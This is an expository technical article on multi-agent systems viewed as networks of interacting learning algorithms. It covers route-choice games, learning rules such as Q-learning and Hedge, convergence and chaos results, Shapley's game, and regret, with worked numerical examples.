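# Multi-agent systems as networks of interacting learning algorithms: how to analyse them, simulate them and judge their risks

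## What a network of learning algorithms is

A network of learning algorithms is a group of agents in which each agent changes its behaviour in response to results that depend on what the others do. Examples include traders in a market, political parties, bacteria in a patch of soil, and programs that set prices or choose routes for cars. Game theorists have studied this kind of learning since at least the early 1950s. Computer scientists later studied it under the name multi-agent reinforcement learning. Biologists arrived at much of the same mathematics by studying natural selection, so a result about commuters sometimes applies to bacteria too.

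The hard part is predicting what the group will do. Someone can know every agent's learning rule exactly and still not know whether the group will settle, keep oscillating, or reach an outcome nobody wanted.

### Sixteen drivers and two roads

Sixteen people drive from the same suburb to the same workplace every morning, and two roads lead there. On either road the trip takes 6 minutes plus 2 minutes for every car that uses it. Each evening all sixteen find out how long both roads took, and the next morning they choose again. Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, ran this game in a laboratory with students, whom they paid more for shorter trips. (Their time units were abstract; minutes are easier to picture.)

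Each driver is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses among actions and changes its choices in response to results, whatever it is made of. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* uses a similar idealisation for biological, social, software and hardware agents. The *actions* here are taking road one and taking road two. The *payoff* is a number measuring how well an action did for an agent, given what the others did, so a driver's payoff is the negative of the travel time.

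A *strategy* is an agent's probabilities of taking each of its actions. For example, a driver might take road one with probability 0.7 and road two with probability 0.3. A *learning rule* is the formula the agent uses to update these probabilities from past results, such as "shift some probability towards whichever road was faster yesterday". Computer scientists usually write "policy" for strategy and "reward" for payoff. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) treat the policy and the learning algorithm as the minimum needed to specify an agent. The distinction matters because two drivers with identical strategies on Monday can have quite different ones by Friday if their learning rules differ.

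A link in the *network* means that one agent's actions affect another's payoff. Each of the sixteen drivers has a link to every other, since any car can slow any other. Links are sparser across a whole city, because a driver in the northern suburbs hardly affects one in the south. Game theorists call a game a *network game* when each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the actions of the agents it has links to.

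A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. With eight cars on each road, every trip takes 22 minutes. A driver who switches becomes the ninth car on the other road, where the trip takes 24 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. Transport researchers call the same condition a user equilibrium or Wardrop equilibrium.

An equilibrium is a resting point, but agents may never reach it, and it can be a bad one. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers choosing between a short road, whose traffic has to give way, and a longer road with priority. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everybody takes the short road and 65.9 seconds if everybody takes the long one. The slower outcome is also an equilibrium, because a driver who switches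 to the short road alone loses time.

### Markets, parties and bacteria

In a market, the agents are traders, funds and trading programs, the actions are buying, selling and waiting, and the payoff is profit. Prices link almost everyone to everyone, but *Market force, ecology and evolution* describes a more informative network, a directed graph of who profits from whom, similar to a food web. Some traders adapt in fractions of a second and others once a quarter. Unlike the commuters' strategies, a trading strategy that earns money has more money behind it the next day. For this reason, *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) treats trading strategies as members of an ecology. It finds, in a deliberately simple model, that shifts of wealth between strategies help predict mispricing and bursts of volatility.

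In a party system, feedback is slower than in commuting and payoffs are harder to define. Parties choose positions, allies and places to campaign. Some want votes, some want seats in government, and some would rather lose than give up a policy, so the same election result can be a success for one and a failure for another. The links run between parties that compete for the same voters. A far-left and a far-right party may take almost no voters from each other while both take them from the centre. Polls give noisy feedback, but a firm result arrives only every four years or so. A party therefore needs about half a century to collect a dozen results, which a commuter collects in under three weeks.

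A population of bacteria can be treated as a single learner even if no single cell learns. Suppose the population contains several types, such as one that releases a toxin and one that does not. The payoff is growth, and types that grow faster than average increase their share of the population. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, point out that these shares can be read as the strategy of a single agent, which makes natural selection the learning rule. The links are chemical, running from each cell to the neighbours that share its food or meet its toxins, and adaptation takes generations. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, recommend this kind of "as if" description for ecosystems and even for the parts of a cell, while granting that nothing in them literally runs such an algorithm.

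The speed of adaptation probably deserves more attention than it gets in comparisons like these. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (Sawicki, Berner and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of adaptation that range from a single neuron to the Earth's climate. When one agent adapts far more slowly than the rest, the fast ones can treat it as a nearly fixed part of their environment. This simplification fails between agents that adapt at comparable speeds.

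### The moving target

A gambler looking for the best of several slot machines, each with fixed odds, is a single learner in a fixed environment. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this bandit problem as the simplest in reinforcement learning. Because the odds never change, old observations stay valid, and the observed average for each machine tends to get closer to the true value with more pulls. The only real difficulty is deciding how often to keep trying machines that look worse. With one well-known method, UCB1, the expected loss compared with always playing the best machine grows only as the logarithm of the number of pulls.

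In the next example, other learners take the place of the machines. On Monday twelve of the sixteen drivers take road one, which needs 30 minutes, and four take road two, which needs 14. Everyone concludes that road two is faster, which is true for Monday. If one driver acts on this and switches, road two carries five cars and the trip takes 16 minutes. If all twelve switch, road two carries sixteen cars and the trip takes 38 minutes, longer than the one they were trying to avoid. On Tuesday evening all sixteen see that road one was empty. They can keep switching back and forth forever without misreading anything, because what each driver learns stops being true when the others learn it and act on it too.

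This is the *moving-target problem*, whose technical name is non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues write that most of what researchers know about a single learner no longer holds when several learn at the same time.

Each agent's learning also changes what the others learn, so, as Shoham and colleagues put it, "one cannot separate learning from teaching". In their example, one agent chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down earns the first agent one point more than Up, whatever the second does. If the first agent always plays Down, the second does best with Left, and they earn 2 points and 1 point respectively. If the first agent always plays Up, the second does best with Right, and they earn 3 and 2. The first agent therefore earns more by sticking to Up, the inferior action, because this teaches the second agent to play Right.

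Cleverer agents sometimes can't get out of this by predicting each other. Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider two people who each show heads or tails, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither knows how much the other values the prizes. If A, who wants to match, predicts tails from B, A plays tails. If B is equally good at predicting, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong because A acted on it. One of them could avoid this by randomising, but a perfectly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between the two sides, and with unknown real-valued payoffs the chance of exact indifference is zero. Foster and Young prove that in a class of such games at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever the learning rules. Their argument relies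 on a game where no pair of fixed choices leaves both players content. It does not apply to the commuters, because the two-road game has fixed choices that leave everyone content. Still, foresight can hurt in less special settings. In the simulations of *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, where agents compete for a resource, even a little foresight made the group unlikely to settle.

Qi and colleagues ran a laboratory version of the sixteen-driver game with three groups of people, for 83 to 94 rounds each. The average number of drivers on road one was 8.04, almost exactly the equilibrium of 8, but the standard deviation was 1.77 and the numbers were still fluctuating when the sessions ended. *Volatile Decision Dynamics* describes the same pattern in an earlier two-route experiment. So people avoid the extreme swings in which every driver chooses the same road, presumably because they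 don't all react at once, but they don't settle into a constant split either. With the travel times above, fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1.77 add only about 0.8 minutes to a 22-minute average trip.

Learning programs can do considerably worse. In the 22-driver simulation, Psarou and colleagues first replaced one human driver with a self-driving car, and every algorithm they tried found the best road quickly. When they replaced ten drivers at once, five of the seven algorithms never settled over thousands of simulated days and chose between the roads more or less at random. The other two settled only after lengthy training. Some algorithms began to have trouble with as few as three to five learners. The particular algorithms may be partly responsible, as Psarou and colleagues suspect that two of the five failed because their design assumes a cooperating team. The two successes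 also show that algorithms can settle while other drivers are learning. But the roads and the goal were the same throughout, and every algorithm had handled them easily as the only learner.

### Why one agent does not reveal the whole

A natural response is to inspect the agents more carefully. If every driver's learning rule is cautious, surely the traffic is calm?

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) show in *The route to chaos in routing games* that this inference fails. Their drivers all use the same standard learning rule and shift only slightly towards the faster road each day. However small the shift, there is a volume of traffic above which the system becomes unstable, because many small corrections in the same direction add up to a large overcorrection. The daily flow on each road then swings around the equilibrium flow, although its average over time still equals the equilibrium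 flow exactly. In the worst case, the average travel time approaches twice the optimum. Drivers follow the same rule whatever the volume of traffic, so the rule alone does not reveal whether the system is stable.

The group can also do things that none of its members attempts. In *An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets*, Patzelt and Pawelzik (2013) built a minimal market in which successful trading strategies gain influence. Together the traders remove predictable price changes, as though the market were one learner with that aim. The same process makes the market extremely sensitive once it is perfectly balanced.

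So someone has to decide from outside what counts as good for the group. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of national economies, which an observer may score by gross domestic product, though that score is not part of the economy. Maisonhaute and colleagues likewise insist on measuring success for the whole system, since one agent's gain may be another's loss.

*Unintended collective behaviour* is a pattern of the whole group that no agent's designer or owner aimed at. It differs from a fault in a single agent, such as a navigation program that sends its car down a dead end because its map is corrupt. An engineer can reproduce that error and repair the program. But when sixteen sound programs swing between two roads, each one passes its test alone, and replacing any one of them changes little. Such behaviour also differs from deliberate coordination, such as a fleet owner ordering the cars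 to block a road, where somebody wanted the result and there is an instruction to find. The usual example of unintended collective behaviour in finance is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) gives a less dramatic example. The researchers simulated 1,035 vehicles on the street network of Ingolstadt in Germany and turned 40% of them into self-driving cars, each of which learned to minimise its own travel time. The self-driving cars' trips became 3.7% shorter and everybody else's became 1.7% longer, although nobody had programmed the cars to slow the others down. The average over all vehicles improved by 0.5%, which would hide the harm from anyone who looked only at that figure. The researchers measured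 the harm after learning had stopped, so it was not a temporary effect of the cars still learning.

Adding a moderate penalty for the delay each car causes to others reduced the harm to 1.1% without making the self-driving cars' own trips longer. These effects are small, and the simulated human drivers do not change their habits once the self-driving cars arrive, so the figures are poor forecasts for Ingolstadt. The simulation does show that the harm can occur even when no car is defective or hostile. An operator who has read the study and changes nothing has chosen to allow the harm, so it can no longer be called unintended.

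### Three questions for the analyst

Predicting such a network means working out whether and where it will settle, and who will be harmed if it does not. The most useful tools depend partly on the network's size. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* suggests game theory for a few agents with much at stake, and complex systems theory for very many interactions that each matter little. Most real cases need some combination of the two.

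Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, as the 22 drivers show. Knowing that they will settle is of limited use without knowing which road they will settle on, since everyone's trip takes about 13 seconds longer in one equilibrium than in the other. The harm from not settling also depends on where the group started. Psarou and colleagues found that when the group started from the good equilibrium, one of the algorithms that never settled raised the average trip from 53.1 to 71.8 seconds, and human drivers were slowed about as much as the self-driving cars. From the bad equilibrium, the same algorithm slowed almost only the cars that used it. Their trips took 82.0 seconds, against 69.9 with the algorithms that did settle, while the remaining human drivers arrived about a second earlier than they otherwise would have.

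## Writing the system down as a model

To calculate what a network of learners will do, a modeller first has to decide who the agents are, what they can do, what they find out, how they learn, who affects whom, who moves when, and whether their surroundings change in response. Some of these decisions determine on their own whether the modelled group settles.

### Agents, actions and information

Anything that reacts to results can be modelled as an agent or as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact only while their strategies stay fixed. A political party whose programme is fixed until the next election can therefore be part of the environment in a model that covers one month, but not in one that covers ten years.

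Most models then give each agent a short, fixed list of actions. The sixteen drivers can choose between two roads, but they cannot take the bus or leave earlier. Even doing nothing is an option only if the modeller includes it. In *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, Chan and Galla (2026) study large populations in which everyone chooses between two actions, and add a separate version in which some players may sit out a round. The number of active players then varies over time, as it does in a market when some traders choose not to trade.

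Agents also differ in what information they receive. The sixteen drivers learned both travel times every evening, which is full information. A real commuter often learns only how long their own trip took, and gets no new information about the other road. Agents don't need to know that they are in a game in either case, because the game is part of the modeller's description of the group. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, point out that their learners have only the rewards they receive.

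### Three learning rules

An agent that uses *Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(a) of the payoff of each action a. After every round it moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest payoff r(a):

new Q(a) = (1 − α) Q(a) + α r(a)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1 the newest payoff has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The agent then converts its estimates into probabilities x(a) with the *softmax* formula, in which the sum runs over all its actions b:

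x(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

T is the exploration rate. A large T makes the probabilities nearly equal, and a small T puts almost all the probability on the action with the highest estimate.

An agent with two actions, estimates of (0, 0), α = 0.1 and T = 0.5 starts by choosing each action half the time. If the payoffs are 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the first estimate becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the second stays at 0. Dividing by T gives 0.2 and 0, whose exponentials are 1.221 and 1, so the new probability of the first action is 1.221/2.221, or about 0.55. If the payoffs never change, this probability is 0.59 after two rounds and 0.79 after ten, and it levels off at 0.88. The agent then still chooses the second action in 12% of rounds, even though that action has always had the lower payoff.

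The *multiplicative weights update* changes the probabilities directly. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, found the same idea in many fields: multiply the weight of each action by 1 + ε r(a), where ε is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. (For travel times and other costs, the plus becomes a minus.) A common variant, Hedge, uses an exponential factor:

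new x(a) = x(a) exp(ε r(a)) / Σ x(b) exp(ε r(b))

With ε = 0.2 and the payoffs of the previous example, Hedge also gives 0.55 after one round, but it reaches 0.88 after ten. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (2016) describes the rule as a running total of each action's payoffs followed by a softmax. Hedge continues towards 1 because these totals keep growing, whereas a Q-learner's estimates can never exceed the largest payoff. The drivers whose traffic became unstable in Chotibut and colleagues' work use this kind of rule.

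Economists wanted a rule that fits people. Camerer and Ho (1997), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed one that distinguishes the payoff an agent received from the payoffs it would have received by acting differently. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, write it as follows:

new Q(a) = ((1 − α) N Q(a) + w(a) r(a)) / new N

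new N = (1 − α)(1 − κ) N + 1

Q(a) is now the "attraction" of an action, and softmax again turns attractions into probabilities. The weight w(a) is 1 for the action the agent took and δ for all the others, so at δ = 0 the agent learns only from the action it took. N measures accumulated experience, and κ determines whether the agent adds payoffs up (κ = 1) or averages them (κ = 0). With κ = 0, δ = 1 and N at its steady-state value of 1/α, the formula becomes the Q-learning update.

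Camerer and Ho fitted the rule to three sets of experimental data and found that δ was generally around 0.5, so people seem to learn about half as much from what they might have earned as from what they did earn. The combined rule generally outperformed the two older theories it contains, pure reinforcement and learning from beliefs about the opponent, though the belief models sometimes did better.

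When δ is below 1, the choice of zero point for the payoffs affects behaviour. Suppose both roads are equally good, δ = 0.5 and κ = 1. If the modeller scores each trip as +1, the attraction of the road taken rises by 1 and that of the other by 0.5, so the driver tends to stay. If each trip is scored as −1, the attraction of the road taken falls by more than that of the other, so the driver tends to switch. The zero point doesn't affect choices in Q-learning with full information, because adding a constant to every payoff shifts all the estimates equally and softmax depends only on their differences.

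### From separate updates to one equation

Theorists usually replace the round-by-round Q-learning rule with an equation for smooth change. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, give the derivation in full. It begins by supposing that updates are so small and frequent that the estimates move continuously:

dQ(a)/dt = α (r(a) − Q(a))

Next comes the softmax formula. Differentiating it shows that an action gains probability when its estimate is rising faster than the average estimate. Here avg( ) means an average over the agent's actions, weighted by their probabilities:

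dx(a)/dt = (x(a)/T) (dQ(a)/dt − avg(dQ/dt))

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dx(a)/dt = (α/T) x(a) (r(a) − avg(r) − (Q(a) − avg(Q)))

The estimates are still in the way, but the logarithm of the softmax formula gives Q(a) = T ln x(a) + C, where C is the same for every action and so cancels when the average is subtracted. It remains to choose T/α rounds as the unit of time, which removes the factor α/T. The result is the *Q-learning equation*:

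dx(a)/dt = x(a) (r(a) − avg(r) − T (ln x(a) − avg(ln x)))

The payoff part raises the probability of actions that do better than average. The part with T pushes common actions down and rare ones up. For an agent with two actions, where x is the probability of the first, the equation shortens to

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (r(1) − r(2) − T ln(x/(1 − x)))

This is zero when ln(x/(1 − x)) = (r(1) − r(2))/T. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and T = 0.5, x = 0.88, which is where the hand calculation settled. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a point where every agent is at rest in this way with T above zero.

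Setting T = 0 leaves

dx(a)/dt = x(a) (r(a) − avg(r))

which is *replicator dynamics*, the equation biologists use for natural selection. Each action grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage over the average.

T = 0 in the softmax formula describes an agent that jumps straight to its best estimate, yet replicator dynamics changes gradually. Sato and Crutchfield's version of the model explains the apparent conflict. Their agents add up payoffs, forget a fraction α of each total every round, and apply softmax with a sensitivity β in place of 1/T. In the resulting equation, β multiplies the payoff part and α multiplies the logarithms, so dividing through by β gives the Q-learning equation with T = α/β. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) defines T as this ratio from the start. T = 0 then means α = 0, which describes an agent with perfect memory and ordinary sensitivity,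 like one that uses Hedge.

So memory loss has the same effect as exploration. Forgetting shrinks all the totals towards zero, which shrinks the differences between actions and moves the probabilities back towards equality. Chan and Galla describe memory loss as a force towards random choice. The Q-learner with α = 0.1 and T = 0.5 makes the same choices in every round as an agent that adds up payoffs, forgets 10% each round and has β = 0.2, so an observer couldn't tell from the choices whether their randomness came from exploration or memory loss.

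From here on, T stands for this combined quantity, whichever interpretation applies. Elsewhere, λ can mean the memory loss alone, as in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), or the ratio α/β, as in Chan and Galla. Pangallo and colleagues call the ratio "irrationality", which seems a little unfair, since discarding old payoffs is sensible when the other agents have changed.

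The smooth equation does not match the step-by-step algorithm exactly. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) treats multiplicative weights as a discrete approximation to replicator dynamics and bounds the error that accumulates. The two stay close for a while if the steps are small, but they can diverge if the steps are large, and then α matters separately from T.

### Adding up the neighbours

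The payoff r(a) has so far been a given number, but in a network it depends on the neighbours. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, attach a table of payoffs to each link. Let Aₖₗ(a, b) be what agent k gets from its link with agent l when k chooses a and l chooses b. The expected payoff of action a for agent k is then

rₖ(a) = Σ Aₖₗ(a, b) xₗ(b)

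where the sum runs over every neighbour l and each of that neighbour's actions b. The agent's payoff as a whole is the average of rₖ(a), weighted by its own probabilities. It must choose one action for all its links at once.

The two-road game fits this form because every extra car causes the same delay. Every trip takes at least 8 minutes (6 for the road and 2 for the driver's own car), and each link adds 2 minutes if the two drivers share a road and nothing if they don't. With seven others on the same road, the trip takes 22 minutes, as before. If the road jammed abruptly at the tenth car, the delay caused by each driver would depend on how many others were there, and no set of tables for pairs could reproduce it.

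A chain of three people illustrates the formula. Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Cleo, but Ana and Cleo are strangers. Every week each of them chooses one of two messaging apps and earns 1 point for each acquaintance who chose the same one. As before, α = 0.1 and T = 0.5. Ana starts with estimates of (1, 0), so she already prefers the first app, while Ben and Cleo start at (0, 0).

In round one, Ben's expected payoff from the first app is 0.88 from Ana plus 0.5 from Cleo, or 1.38. From the second app it is 0.12 plus 0.5, or 0.62. His estimates become 0.138 and 0.062, and his probability of choosing the first app rises to 0.538. Cleo sees only Ben, who was undecided when the round began, so both apps offer her the same expected payoff. Ana also sees only Ben, and her preference for the first app weakens. In round two, Cleo responds to Ben's new preference.

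| Probability of the first app | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After round one | 0.858 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| After round two | 0.837 | 0.570 | 0.504 |

Influence travels one link per round and weakens quickly as it goes. Ana's early decline is temporary. If the three continue, Ben settles near 0.95 and the other two near 0.86, because Ben has two acquaintances to match and they have one each. In general, the amount of exploration needed to guarantee settling depends on the payoff tables and the shape of the network.

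### Averages, samples and the order of moves

The chain used expected payoffs, as if Ben could see Ana's probability of 0.88. In a real week he sees one choice from each acquaintance. With probability 0.44 both choose the first app, and his probability of choosing it rises to 0.60. With probability 0.50 they split, and his probability doesn't change. With probability 0.06 both choose the second app, and his probability moves the wrong way, to 0.40.

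Modellers justify the averages by assuming that agents play many rounds between updates, which is called batch learning. The resulting equations are deterministic, so they leave out the effects of chance. Opinions differ on how much this matters. Pangallo and colleagues found that sampling mostly made their results less sharp, but Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, point to earlier studies in which noise changed the long-run behaviour, for example by keeping oscillations going.

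Averaging also removes the distinction between actions taken and not taken, since the agent takes every action over a long batch. Pangallo and colleagues therefore set δ = 1 in their averaged equations. Camerer and Ho estimated δ at 0.5, which suggests that people give less weight to the payoffs of actions they didn't take, and the averaged model leaves this out.

Partial information also makes an agent learn slowly about the actions it rarely uses. If it uses an action in one round out of ten, it updates its estimate of that action only in those rounds. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) describes one remedy, which is to divide each update by the probability of the action. This leads back to the same smooth equation, which is convenient for analysis, but it is an assumption about the agent, and a program without the correction will follow a different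 path.

The order of moves can matter even more. Suppose the twelve drivers on the slower road decide one at a time, each knowing how many cars are on each road. The first switches, because being one of five cars on road two is better than being one of twelve on road one. Three more switch for the same reason, which leaves eight cars on each road, and nobody else wants to move. When the same drivers decide all at once, with the same payoffs, they swing between the roads forever, so the difference comes only from timing.

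Staggering the updates changes the app example less. The news reaches Cleo in round one if Ana updates first, then Ben, then Cleo, but not if they update in the opposite order. Simultaneous moves are easier to write down, and they suit sealed-bid auctions or commuters who all leave at eight. In a model of traders who watch a screen and act whenever they like, simultaneous moves can produce swings caused by the model's timing.

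### When the environment changes too

So far the payoff tables have been fixed. For two fishing boats they change, because the catch depends on how many fish there are, which depends on earlier catches. The usual model for this is a *stochastic game*, in which the environment is always in one of several states, such as "many fish" or "few fish". The current state and everyone's actions together determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A strategy now needs a separate set of action probabilities for each state.

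Agents in such a game have to care about where their actions lead. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. Barfuss and colleagues derived equations for this case by letting the batch of rounds between updates grow without limit. For Q-learners, with s for the state, their update is

new x(s, a) = x(s, a) exp(α E(s, a)/T) / Σ x(s, b) exp(α E(s, b)/T)

E(s, a) = (1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ V(s, a) − T ln x(s, a)

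R(s, a) is the average immediate payoff of action a in state s. V(s, a) is the average value of the best action in whichever state comes next. The last term is the familiar pull towards random choice, and with a single state and γ = 0 the whole update is ordinary Q-learning. (Barfuss and colleagues write β for 1/T, which differs from Sato and Crutchfield's β.)

The same method covers two other standard algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA learners value the next state by the action they will probably take there instead of the best one. Actor-critic learners keep a separate estimate of how good each state is, and the T ln x term drops out of their update. With one state and γ = 0, that update becomes Hedge with ε = α/T.

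The difference shows in their test case, a series of penalty kicks between two players who sometimes swap the roles of keeper and kicker. Only the first player's choices determine when they swap. If both play randomly, each earns 0.5 per round. With T = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, the Q-learners and SARSA learners reached this random play after about 600 steps, while the actor-critic learners behaved in an apparently chaotic way. At a learning rate of 0.8, the Q-learners and SARSA learners cycled, and the actor-critic learners stopped at a point where the first player won every round. This shows that a modelled group can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, since the loser could have gained by kicking or jumping to the other side. The learners stayed there because the probability of doing so had fallen to zero, and a rule that multiplies probabilities cannot raise it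 again.

Barfuss and colleagues did not compare their equations with agents that learn from individual rounds, so it is still unclear how well the averages describe such agents. The equations also assume that every agent sees the true state and that no state is permanent. The second assumption rules out, for example, a fish stock that collapses for good.

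## Finding out what theory can and cannot settle

For some networks of learners, a theorem already establishes how the agents will behave in the long run, and a simulation would only confirm it. These theorems prove either a stronger or a weaker result, and the two are easy to confuse. In some games the strategies themselves settle, which is the stronger result. For example, when drivers repeatedly choose between roads, each driver may end up choosing road one with a fixed probability. In other games only the averages over time settle, and the agents never stop changing their behaviour.

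The gap between the two can be large. When all sixteen drivers switch roads together every day, the average flow exactly equals the equilibrium flow, but every trip takes 38 minutes instead of 22.

### Where learners settle

The two-road game is a *potential game*, which means that whenever one agent improves its own payoff, a single number for the whole group falls by the same amount. Here that number is the sum, over both roads, of 8 minutes for the first car on the road, 10 for the second, 12 for the third and so on. With twelve cars on road one and four on road two, the total is 272. As four drivers switch one after another, it falls to 258, 248, 242 and 240, each time by the minutes that the driver saves. The total can't fall for ever, so drivers who switch one at a time, and only to save time, always end in equilibrium.

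In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave a test for whether a game has a potential. One agent switches actions, then another does, then the first switches back, then the second. The game has a potential if, for every such loop, the agents' gains and losses from their own switches add up to zero. The game with two drivers alone on the roads passes, since each 2-minute saving comes with a 2-minute loss. The heads-or-tails game fails because the loser can gain by switching at each of the four steps, which makes the sum greater than zero.

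When everyone updates at once, the size of the steps matters as well. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, restate the exact limit for a large population that uses multiplicative weights on two roads. Let b be the equilibrium share of road one, and let a measure how strongly the whole population reacts to an imbalance. Near the equilibrium, one round of learning multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − a b(1 − b). If this factor is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects. The drivers therefore settle only if

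a ≤ 2/(b(1 − b))

For two equal roads, the limit on a is 8. With the travel times above and the sixteen drivers treated as a smooth flow, a is 64 times the Hedge step ε, so ε can be at most 0.125. Doubling the number of drivers would halve this maximum. Above the limit, the flow swings as Chotibut and colleagues found, and only its average settles. Adaptive step sizes don't necessarily help. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) prove that chaos can persist in large populations even if drivers take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better.

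In a *zero-sum game*, one agent's gain is always another's loss. Under many learning rules, the strategies' averages over time settle in these games, but the strategies themselves usually don't. Under Hedge and related rules, they circle the equilibrium, spiral away from it or become chaotic. Strategies do converge under optimistic mirror descent, a family of rules that use the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Exploration can also make them converge. Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents who follow the Q-learning equation with any T above zero settle at a single quantal response equilibrium in zero-sum network games.

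All this assumes that agents know what their other actions would have earned. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) studies agents who see only a noisy measurement of their own payoff. Chasparis's earlier rule reinforces the action an agent took, in proportion to the payoff, and adds rare random experiments. In coordination games, agents who use it spend nearly all their time at equilibria in which no agent randomises, provided the experiments are rare enough. The new rule also gives each agent an aspiration level, a slow running average of its payoffs, and weakens the reinforcement when a payoff falls short of it. The aim is to cover *weakly acyclic* games, in which some sequence of one-agent improvements leads to an equilibrium from any starting point. These games are a much larger family than potential games.

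### Shapley's game

In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, each agent plays the best action against the average of the other's past play. In zero-sum games the averages converge to equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a small game in which the averages never converge.

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if their number is one above the first player's, counting 1 as one above 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number equally often and earn an average of a third of a point per round.

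Suppose both start with 1. She notices and moves to 2. He stays on 1 until 2 has become her most frequent number, then moves to 2 as well, and she moves to 3 once 2 has become his most frequent number. They repeat the same six combinations in the same order forever. Each run of one combination has to outweigh a longer history than the run before, so it lasts about 1.47 times as long, and each cycle of six takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The averages therefore never settle either, and the share of 1s in his record keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

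Failing to reach equilibrium doesn't necessarily mean doing badly, and here the players do better by cycling. The cycle skips the three combinations in which nobody scores, so together the players earn one point per round, compared with two thirds of a point in equilibrium.

Conversely, players' average choices can converge to an equilibrium while the players earn less than that equilibrium would give them. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example in which two players choose left or right and earn nothing if their choices differ. If both choose left, they earn 1 and √2 respectively, and if both choose right, they earn √2 and 1. If their first choices differ, fictitious play makes them always switch at the same time, so their choices never match. Their average choices converge to an equilibrium in which independent randomising would earn each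 player 0.59 per round, but they actually earn nothing.

| Game and rule | Strategies | Averages over time |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads, Hedge with small steps | settle | settle |
| Two roads, Hedge with large steps | cycle or become chaotic | settle |
| Zero-sum, replicator dynamics with an equilibrium that mixes all actions | circle | settle |
| Zero-sum network, Q-learning equation with T > 0 | settle | settle |
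| Shapley's game, fictitious play | cycle | cycle |

Fictitious play's failure to converge in Shapley's game may be typical. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) reports a standing conjecture that fictitious play can stably reach a unique equilibrium that mixes all actions only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

### Regret and what it guarantees

Theorists wanted a guarantee that holds in every game, and they found one by asking for less than equilibrium. An agent's *regret* for an action k is the average amount it would have gained by playing k in every round, if the others had behaved just as they did:

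R(k) = (1/n) Σ (rₜ(k) − rₜ)

The sum runs over the n rounds so far, rₜ(k) is what k would have earned in round t, and rₜ is what the agent earned. For example, a driver in the group that switches roads together averages 38 minutes a trip. If she had always taken road one, her trips would have alternated between 38 and 8 minutes, for an average of 23, so her regret is 15 minutes.

An agent has vanishing regret if its largest R(k) tends to zero or below, whatever the other agents do. Hedge achieves this if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. With constant steps, some regret can remain, so drivers can have the right average flow and still spend too long in traffic.

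Vanishing regret explains why the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. When the two players' largest regrets are added, their actual payoffs cancel because one is minus the other. The sum is the total that the players could gain if each switched from their average strategy to their best action against the other's average. If the regrets vanish, so does this possible gain, and the averages approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching.

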